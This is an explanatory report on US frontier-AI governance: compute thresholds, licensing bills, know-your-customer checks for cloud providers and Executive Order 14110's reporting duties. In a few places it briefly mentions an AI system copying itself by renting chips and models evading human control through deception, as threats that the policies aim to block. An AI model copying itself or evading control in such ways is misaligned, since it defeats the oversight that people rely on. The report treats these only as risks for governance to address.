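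Training compute has also become a worse proxy for what a system can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that developers now combine several models with other software, and that the resulting system's abilities depend on that software and the computing power used to run it, as well as on the original training. A threshold that counts only training operations would treat two systems built from the same models alike, even if one had far better tools and much more time to work on each problem.

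In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) took up the same questions. Its 24 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Shavit, who had designed the chip inspections. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition is based on danger, and compute is one possible way to turn it into a rule that an agency can apply.

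"Frontier AI Regulation" gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them. Preventing misuse is hard once a model is in use. Models also spread quickly, because someone who copies or steals the weights avoids the cost of training. The first reason supports checks during development, and the third supports checks before release, since nobody can recall published weights.

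Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards with experts, require developers to register and report so that officials can see what is being built, and make sure that developers comply. Their first standards resemble Microsoft's list, with a risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring afterwards. Governments could enforce the standards through licensing or, as a weaker option, let a regulator punish violations after the fact. The group compared licences for AI with those for aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, and warned that companies could capture the regulator. The proposals were more cautious about timing than many of their critics assumed. The group thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive, and Altman had told the Senate that he wanted licences mainly for the more powerful systems still to come.

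Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to act sooner. On 8 September they published a bipartisan framework for a law requiring companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. They gave GPT-4, which was already on the market, as an example of such a model. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of its data and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit companies, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.

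Unlike Microsoft's plan, the framework also covered models for risky uses such as facial recognition, many of which need very little compute, and it proposed no licences for data centres. Instead, the senators proposed limiting exports of advanced AI models and chips to China, Russia and other rivals. Their framework would also have let people harmed by AI sue the developer, which the companies had not asked for.

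### Who benefits from a licence

Licences usually cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. GeekWire raised this point the day Microsoft published its plan, noting that Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance and that few other companies could match its resources for getting through a licensing process. Microsoft had also offered to help governments define the threshold and requirements for a licence. Because Microsoft sells cloud computing, a rule requiring every powerful model to run in a licensed data centre would also have brought it customers.

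Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected the cost of training a given model to keep falling, so that more people could train one without a licence. They argued that licences would restrain the companies that obey the law and leave society dependent on a few models, with thousands of products sharing the flaws of the model they rely on.

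Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, published a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation* in July. He compared a model to a general-purpose tool such as a computer, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. He argued that a safety rule for models would therefore end up restricting who could have them. The government and a few companies would keep full access to the most powerful technology of the age, and everyone else would get whatever limited version those companies chose to sell. Howard thought that concentrating power this way could be more dangerous than allowing wide access, and he wanted the law to regulate how models are used.

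Others accused the companies of bad faith. In October the AI researcher Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open models and were stirring up fears of extinction to get rules against them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulators. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was publishing its models' weights. A company's motive for supporting a rule is also weak evidence of whether the rule is good. OpenAI and Microsoft could profit from a licence that the public needs, just as established airlines profit from safety rules that keep out cheaper and worse competitors.

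If a developer needed 20 specialists at $300,000 each to obtain and keep a licence, they would cost $6 million a year. At the rental price assumed earlier for the Sanders–Casar pause, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 operations about $140 million. The specialists would add 43 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and 4 per cent to that of the larger one. Developers also spend a great deal on staff and experiments, so the real shares would be smaller, but the burden would still fall much more heavily on the smaller developer.

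The main reply to the objection is to set a high threshold. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and Smith wrote that the "rich ecosystem" of existing models should stay outside the system. In 2023 a high threshold would have exempted open models. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta published that July, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^26.

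A year later the margin was almost gone. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, whose weights it also published, would have crossed a threshold of 10^25 but not one of 10^26. If the training compute of open models had kept growing at the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues reported, it would have reached 10^26 about eight months later.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed licensing threshold just as they weaken a fixed cap. But if the agency lowers the threshold, as Altman thought might be necessary, licensing will gradually extend to the start-ups and open projects that the threshold was supposed to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against licensing as a permanent way to keep dangerous capabilities rare, but weaker against licensing as a way to examine the most capable models first, while only a few companies can afford to build them. Such examination lets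 the world learn about a new danger some time before models that pose it become cheap to build.

Smith's other two replies concern the data centres. Developers could choose among several licensed providers, or build their own data centre and apply for a licence on the same technical terms. These options would prevent Microsoft from becoming a gatekeeper by law, but would do little for newcomers in practice. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and licensing would not create more providers. The right to build a data centre helps mainly those who can afford one. Small cloud companies are the main concern, since they would have to pay for the security a licence requires out of much lower revenue. Nor do the replies help developers who want to publish weights, because adding licensed sites would not remove the restriction to those sites.

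### From licensing to voluntary review

None of the proposals of 2023 became law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, required developers of very large models to report to the government but not to get its permission. According to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government later came to worry about overregulation and actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Under the rules that gained support, developers would write and publish their own safety frameworks instead of waiting for approval.

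President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, kept to the voluntary approach. It asks companies to let the government examine an advanced model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order does not impose formal licensing or compulsory clearance. It also has no compute threshold. Classified tests of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".

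The administration moved from a compute threshold to capability tests, as Microsoft had recommended in 2023. But anyone can look up a compute threshold, while a developer cannot work out from secret tests whether its next model will be covered. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that the scheme will have gaps if important developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

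Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models it had just released. Companies that saw this may well treat a voluntary review as compulsory. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. A licensing law would at least have to state who needs a licence and on what conditions, and would normally let applicants appeal. The White House task force on superintelligence has since gone beyond reviews and given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

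### Three bills in Congress

In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bill for mandatory evaluation of advanced AI under the Department of Energy. Their 2023 framework had named GPT-4 as an example but gave no compute threshold. The new bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

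By December three other bills had become the leading proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and found that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ on whether a developer needs permission.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Permission before release |
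|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Not required, but the government can stop a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Required |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

The MONITOR Act is the closest successor to Altman's proposal. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would effectively make the Trump administration's current practice law.

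The FRONTIER Act would also require licences, but for inspectors rather than developers. Under the July version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, the largest developers would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and independent of the AI industry. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days at first, and later for renewable periods of 90 days. The Secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that needs a licence has to satisfy the agency before release, whereas this bill would make the government prove its case, so a model would stay on the market if the evidence were unclear.

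The inspectors' standard is permissive too. A developer meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would therefore pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected loss is $10 billion. A developer can pass even if the people who would suffer the damage are not the ones who would get the benefits.

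The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. It then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Only large developers must write a safety framework and have it audited every year, and only very large ones must hire a licensed verifier.

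These tiers answer the objection about small companies well. For a developer that spends $1 billion in three years, the 20 specialists in the earlier example would cost less than 2 per cent of that. The tiers leave a gap, though, because a developer must meet both conditions to be placed in a higher one. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier whatever it trains. It would have to report serious safety incidents, and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but no outside verifier would be checking for the danger that would justify such an order.

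The bill would let the regulator raise the compute threshold but never lower it. It requires officials to consider advances in algorithms when they review the threshold, although such advances would usually be a reason to lower it. Congress would have to act if a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This restriction settles the agency's dilemma in favour of newcomers, whereas Altman in 2023 had wanted a threshold that could fall.

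Representative Lori Trahan, who worked on the July bill with Obernolte, has since revised it without him. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in force. It is less certain whether the other two bills have a compute trigger. Hashim and colleagues do not mention one in their comparison, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act as a law for "frontier" models without giving a numerical threshold.

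The SAFE AI Act could also affect compute through a clause that would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to frontier models. Compute is the input officials can measure most easily, so the clause could let them cap it. This goes further than either Altman or Smith did in 2023, and resembles the yearly limit on growth that OpenAI's leaders suggested in the same month as Altman's testimony. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, and it has one Republican supporter.

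The size of the threshold is still in dispute. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, objected that the bill treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Exceeding that threshold costs little by the estimate above, so the worry about start-ups is reasonable if the duties are heavy and there is no further size test.

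Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attacked the same draft from the other side. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The critics of 2023 had expected large companies to ask for strict rules that only they could afford, whereas Hashim objected that a large company had asked for lenient ones. A low compute threshold is compatible with strict or lenient rules, because it determines only how many developers a law covers.

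## Identity checks by cloud providers: the Egan and Heim proposal

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to establish who is behind any customer that uses enough compute to train a frontier model. The companies would report high-risk customers to the government and refuse service where the rules demanded it. This would help a licensing agency find out who is training large models, since developers that want to avoid a licence will not volunteer the information. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

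Banks have long had to make such "know your customer" (KYC) checks, and Brad Smith had suggested them for AI in May. Earlier in 2023, Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and two colleagues had proposed a British version in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They complained that an expert review of the country's computing needs had spent only one short paragraph on the risks of compute-intensive AI and made no recommendations about them. They wanted providers of very large amounts of compute to check customers against blacklists and to consider whether a customer might use the compute to abuse human rights. They expected this to affect only a handful of customers.

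Egan and Heim also wanted to address a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. They preferred identity checks with targeted refusals to the complete ban on Chinese cloud customers that some in Congress wanted.

### Who would have to identify themselves

The checks would begin at a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time. Only a handful of models had needed that much, and the paperwork would be a small burden compared with the estimated $50 million cost of training GPT-4. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, and might lower it as algorithms improved or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

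A customer above the threshold would give its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would also name its beneficial owners and give their dates of birth, home addresses and identity numbers. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or has substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the compute was for, and who else would use it if the customer planned to sublet it.

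After that, the provider would watch whether the customer's overall use matched the stated purpose. For example, a company that had said it would run a finished model might start using its chips in a way that looked like training. The provider would report customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile include companies on US sanctions and export lists, companies with strong links to a country of concern, companies whose funding is unclear, and anyone who asks for much more compute than the leading models need. Successful developers fit that last description whenever they train a bigger model, so the government would also hear about record-breaking runs by respectable companies. This was partly the aim, since Egan and Heim wanted officials to get early warning of sudden advances.

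Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. The government could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Providers would record refusals as well as sales. In a footnote, they add that the checks should ensure a real legal entity is behind each account, so that an AI system trying to copy itself could not rent chips.

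### Counting chip-hours

A cloud company does not need new equipment to tell when a customer is approaching the threshold, because it already bills by the chip-hour. For a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, such as an H100 at 16-bit precision:

one chip-hour: 10^15 × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10^18 operations at most

10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours at least

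At 40 per cent of peak speed, the same run would take about 69 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and that chips were so scarce in 2023 that customers who wanted thousands had to ask well in advance. The provider would therefore know about most large customers before they started.

For customers whose computing needs grow over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and a customer ran 20,000 H100s around the clock, the provider would get the first warning after 29 days and the second after 46. The customer would reach the threshold after 58 days, and the provider would have to cut off its access if it had not passed the checks by then.

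These dates assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent of peak, the customer would have performed only 4 × 10^25 operations after 58 days, so the provider would check too early. The provider could also check too late, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training, and the invoice does not show the number format. A cautious provider would therefore start its checks at 14 million chip-hours.

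A larger difficulty is that an invoice covers all of a customer's computing. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute on a project as the final training run takes, because of experiments. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training any model that large. Usage also accumulates over time, so a company that rents just 1,000 H100s would reach 28 million chip-hours after a little over three years. The scheme needs either a counting period, which Egan and Heim leave unspecified, or a second test based on the speed of the cluster.

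Egan and Heim expected few customers' usage to fall near the threshold, because frontier developers spend so much more than everyone else. This expectation was reasonable for a threshold at the frontier of 2023, but it becomes less reasonable as ordinary companies' spending catches up with a fixed threshold.

### What a provider can tell without reading the data

Chip-hours show how much a customer could have computed, but a company training a model and a company serving one to millions of users may use the same number of them. To tell the two apart, Egan and Heim would look at the type of cluster and how its chips are connected, both of which the customer specifies when ordering. Heim and colleagues examined ways to make this distinction in more detail in 2024.

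| Information | What it helps to establish | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet address | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
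| Activity of the processors and memory in each machine | How many operations the chips performed | Some providers do | Yes, but the work probably slows down |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is and how the customer trained it | No | The provider cannot normally see it |

A large training run typically keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, and the chips exchange data among themselves in regular patterns but send little to the outside world. A model serving the public receives requests and sends answers all day, and its load varies with demand. Software can learn to recognise these patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, a classifier was 95 per cent accurate at telling apart AI jobs with ten different model designs.

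The accuracy reported for these classifiers may be lower in a cloud provider's hands. Researchers tested them mostly on jobs they ran themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and none of the jobs was disguised. Errors also matter more when reportable training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it must report, and its classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time. It will flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 other jobs, so more than four in five of its reports would be mistaken.

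Heim and colleagues recommend using the classifier to check what customers say they will run. The software compares each customer's declaration with the pattern, and staff question the customer if the two don't match. Customers might disguise a training run by using unusual number formats or sending fake traffic, but this wastes computing power. A disguise that added a fifth to the cost of a $140 million run would cost $28 million, which would deter a company trying to save money but might not deter a government.

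Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data except in limited circumstances, such as a legal order, and confidential computing can make looking technically impossible. Confidential computing uses a protected area in the processor, called a trusted execution environment, to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. H100s have one, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel. Providers can still count chip-hours when confidential computing hides the model's weights, the training text and the users' questions, because they can see how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how much electricity the chips used.

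The same technology might eventually let a customer prove one fact to its provider, such as that it ran a certain safety test or left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing anything else about its work. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. Until then, providers can check rules about the size of a training run but not about its contents.

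### How far the comparison with banks holds

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the identity and reporting rules for US banks, but their own account of how those rules worked gives reasons for caution.

For more than a decade after the reporting rules began in 1972, regulators did not enforce them, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply only after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators must be willing to impose serious penalties from the start. Penalties for cloud companies would have to be much larger than the bank's. By the estimate used earlier, a provider earns about $140 million in rent from a training run of 10^26 operations, and $500,000 is less than 0.4 per cent of that.

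As enforcement improved, customers also learned to evade the rules. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller sums across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. The equivalent for AI is to divide a training run among several cloud companies.

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations on 32,000 H100s, which takes about 90 days at 40 per cent of peak. It could train for 30 days with one provider, save the weights, and continue with a second and then a third. Each would bill 23 million chip-hours, below the threshold of 28 million but just above the warning level of 80 per cent. With six providers and 15 days at each, each would bill 11.5 million chip-hours, too few to trigger a warning. But each provider would still notice a customer renting 32,000 chips, enough to reach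 the threshold in 36 days at full speed. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the customer's total usage.

A developer could instead rent smaller clusters from several providers at once, and neither measure would detect this at any single company. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that new algorithms could make frontier-scale training possible on scattered hardware. Heim and colleagues had argued that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting a run impractical, because each generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers. The argument holds for a run ten times the threshold, but a run of twice the threshold needs only three providers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*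 (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs, although many are probably too small to supply a useful share of such a run.

Customers could also use shell companies to hide their identity, as money launderers do. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to start in January 2024, which required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, would make this harder. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a foreign buyer that sets up an American shell company no longer has to be reported as its owner. Cloud companies would have to do more themselves to find out who owns their customers. For difficult cases, Heim and colleagues suggest copying the banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's owners.

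US institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of Egan and Heim's scheme, because banks must check millions of ordinary customers. Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of cloud and hosting companies, cites a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Even $4,500 would be about 0.003 per cent of the rent for a run of 10^26 operations. Delay could do more harm, since the reviews took 31 to 210 days. A start-up that had to wait seven months for its chips might not survive, so a workable scheme would need a deadline for the checks.

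The coalition was objecting to a much broader US rule, proposed in January 2024, that would require providers to identify all their foreign customers. It also quoted a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that collecting identity documents from foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious actors. That is a serious objection to the broad rule, because hackers need only a few cheap servers, which they can rent under a stolen name. Negotiating a contract for tens of thousands of chips under a stolen name is much harder, although a shell company funded by a government might manage it.

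### Privacy, competition law and customers who leave

Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection by noting that providers would use information they already have for billing and would not open anyone's files. Heim and colleagues add that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect people, while frontier customers are companies. This second argument is only partly convincing, because the home address and date of birth of a company's owner are personal data. But the scheme would collect these details from very few people, who have usually already given them to their bank.

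The problem is harder when the customer is abroad. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A US law that made Microsoft report the owners of a French company to Washington could easily fail in court for the same reason. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers instead report such a customer to its own government, which would share some of the information with the United States under an agreement. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the think tank ITIF has objected that KYC duties for cloud companies conflict with other regulations, including privacy rules.

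Extending the checks from training to the everyday use of models (inference) would be much more intrusive. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that training involves a few identifiable customers running long jobs, whereas a deployed model receives huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other software. To monitor these requests, a provider would have to look at what individual people are asking. Egan and Heim's proposal excludes inference, which makes it easier to defend but leaves a growing share of AI compute uncovered.

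The best defence against customers splitting their work across providers is for the providers to share information about them, but US antitrust law limits such sharing. Egan and Heim cite a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they ask for similar guidance on compute. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. This would identify a customer that used the same name with both providers, but not one that used a different shell company for each.

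*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) develops the idea into regular audits. Twice a year, providers would report the total operations sold to each customer, with billing records as evidence. An information-sharing platform would help them notice customers who had split their work across providers. Because a 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports, the audits would help establish what had happened, but stopping a run would require the continuous warnings that Egan and Heim proposed.

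Customers could also move to a country without checks. Egan and Heim concede that if the United States acted alone, it could drive away customers who value privacy and weaken its own cloud industry over time. They propose that the United States first try diplomacy, starting with Europe and Japan, and in the longer term help set up an organisation like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that do not meet them. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries that refused to join.

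The threat would be effective while other countries depend on American chip designs, but using it would encourage them to look for alternatives. Heim and colleagues also doubt that governments would cooperate as readily as they do on money laundering. Most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but some may be glad to attract AI companies with lighter rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

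### From identity checks to four roles

Cloud providers that know who their customers are could do more than report them. Heim, Egan and colleagues describe four roles for such providers.

As a *securer*, the provider protects the models in its data centres from theft. Large providers already guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop most opportunistic criminals, but almost certainly not hackers working for a determined state. Heim and colleagues want stricter standards wherever customers train or run frontier models.

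As a *record keeper*, the cloud provider stores information about who used how much compute. In many cases the government would see these records only if it had a legal reason to ask, such as investigating who trained a model that caused an accident.

A provider acting as a *verifier* checks what customers claim. A developer might say that it had used its chips to train several small models, none of which needed reporting. The provider would compare that claim with the pattern of use and report serious discrepancies to the regulator. Before letting a developer start a very large training run, the provider could also require proof that the developer had notified the government.

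An *enforcer* can respond to a violation by slowing the customer's computing, reducing the number of chips it can use, stopping a particular job or closing the account. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification because a regulator may have other evidence against a customer or may prefer a fine to a shutdown.

The four roles partly conflict. The better a provider secures its customers' data, even from its own staff, the less it can verify. Proofs based on confidential computing would ease this conflict if they worked reliably. The provider also has a financial interest in its customers' success, especially when it has invested in them, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues therefore propose spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and perhaps licences for providers. Developers that own their clusters have no outside provider and would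 need direct inspection.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further than the Egan and Heim proposal. It would make identity checks part of a licensing system or a pause, and require providers to deny unverified users the compute needed for frontier training.

### A voluntary refusal in 2025

A cloud company can already withdraw services from customers who break its terms of service. The Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid such surveillance. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

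Microsoft reached this conclusion without opening the customer's files. Its reviewers used financial statements, internal documents and messages, which included information on the unit's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. This supports Egan and Heim's view that a provider can learn much from its own business records. However, Microsoft started the review only because of the Guardian. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft already knew who the customer was, and an identity check would not have told it what was in the recordings.

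The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, according to a later Guardian report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources cited in that report said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntarily vetting security researchers who wanted their most capable models, but those schemes control access to hosted models, not chips. Some customer checks have since become compulsory for companies that rent out chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster,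 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre operator that wants these chips therefore has to find out who owns its customers.

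## Reporting thresholds: Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the same month Egan and Heim published their proposal. It was the first US measure to impose legal duties based on the amount of compute used in training. Section 4.2 required developers of very large models, owners of very large clusters, and cloud companies whose foreign customers trained very large models to report to the Commerce Department. Some of these duties would apply only once the department had written the rules, and none of the companies needed its permission. President Trump revoked the order after less than 15 months, but its main threshold, 10^26 operations, is still used in state law.

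### What developers had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, gave the department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of weights and many possible uses, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

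The order used compute, which a developer can calculate before training, as the test for reporting until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected the process from interference. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report test results on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence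 real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. This interim duty covered only tests "the company has conducted", so a company that had run none had no results to report.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was low enough to cover models trained by groups much smaller than the big laboratories. A hundred H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would reach it in 29 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $140,000 to rent, which a university group could afford. But a model trained only on DNA hardly fits the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires training on "broad data", and the order did not explain how to reconcile the definition with the threshold.

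### Clusters at the threshold

The second duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, whether or not they trained models on it. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Machines counted as one cluster only if they were in a single data centre and connected, directly or through one another, by links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

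For chips that perform 10^15 operations per second:

chips needed: 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000

time to reach 10^26 operations at peak: 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

time at 40 per cent of peak: 1,000,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

At the H100 power consumption given earlier, such a cluster draws about 128 megawatts before networking and cooling. Its owner could complete a reportable training run in a month. An owner of 50,000 chips could complete one in 58 days and would have to report the run but not the cluster, so the department's list would have left out many clusters capable of a reportable run.

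The order also did not say which number format to use when calculating a cluster's speed. By September 2024 xAI was operating a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Its peak speed was 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, about 1 per cent below the threshold, but nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. The text did not clearly require the owner of such a cluster to report it, though a cautious owner would have done so.

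### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The order told the department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Many foreign customers buy American cloud services from a local reseller, so providers would also have to stop supplying any foreign reseller that did not send them the same reports. The providers would pass these reports on to the department. Further rules would require foreign resellers to check their customers' identities.

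Until the department decided which models had these capabilities, the order again used a compute test, but a stricter one. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign company that rented 50,000 H100s for two months could therefore have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations without its provider having to report it, while an American company doing the same would have had to file its own report.

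### Two legal bases

Congress had passed no law on AI training, so the order relied on two older statutes and, as a result, treated American and foreign developers differently.

The duties on developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president make sure that American industry can supply the armed forces. Under the act, the government can demand information from companies to study whether an industry can support national defence. It can also inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposal to make the reports regular, explains that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI. The government therefore needed to know which American companies were building the most capable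 models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also needed to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

This reasoning is convincing for questions about who is building large models and how well they protect the weights. It is less convincing for a chatbot that no defence company plans to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the Commerce Department's export controls, said when it announced the proposal that the reports would be vital for ensuring that these technologies meet stringent standards of safety and reliability, but the proposal set no such standards. The order ended before any court had ruled on whether the act could support it.

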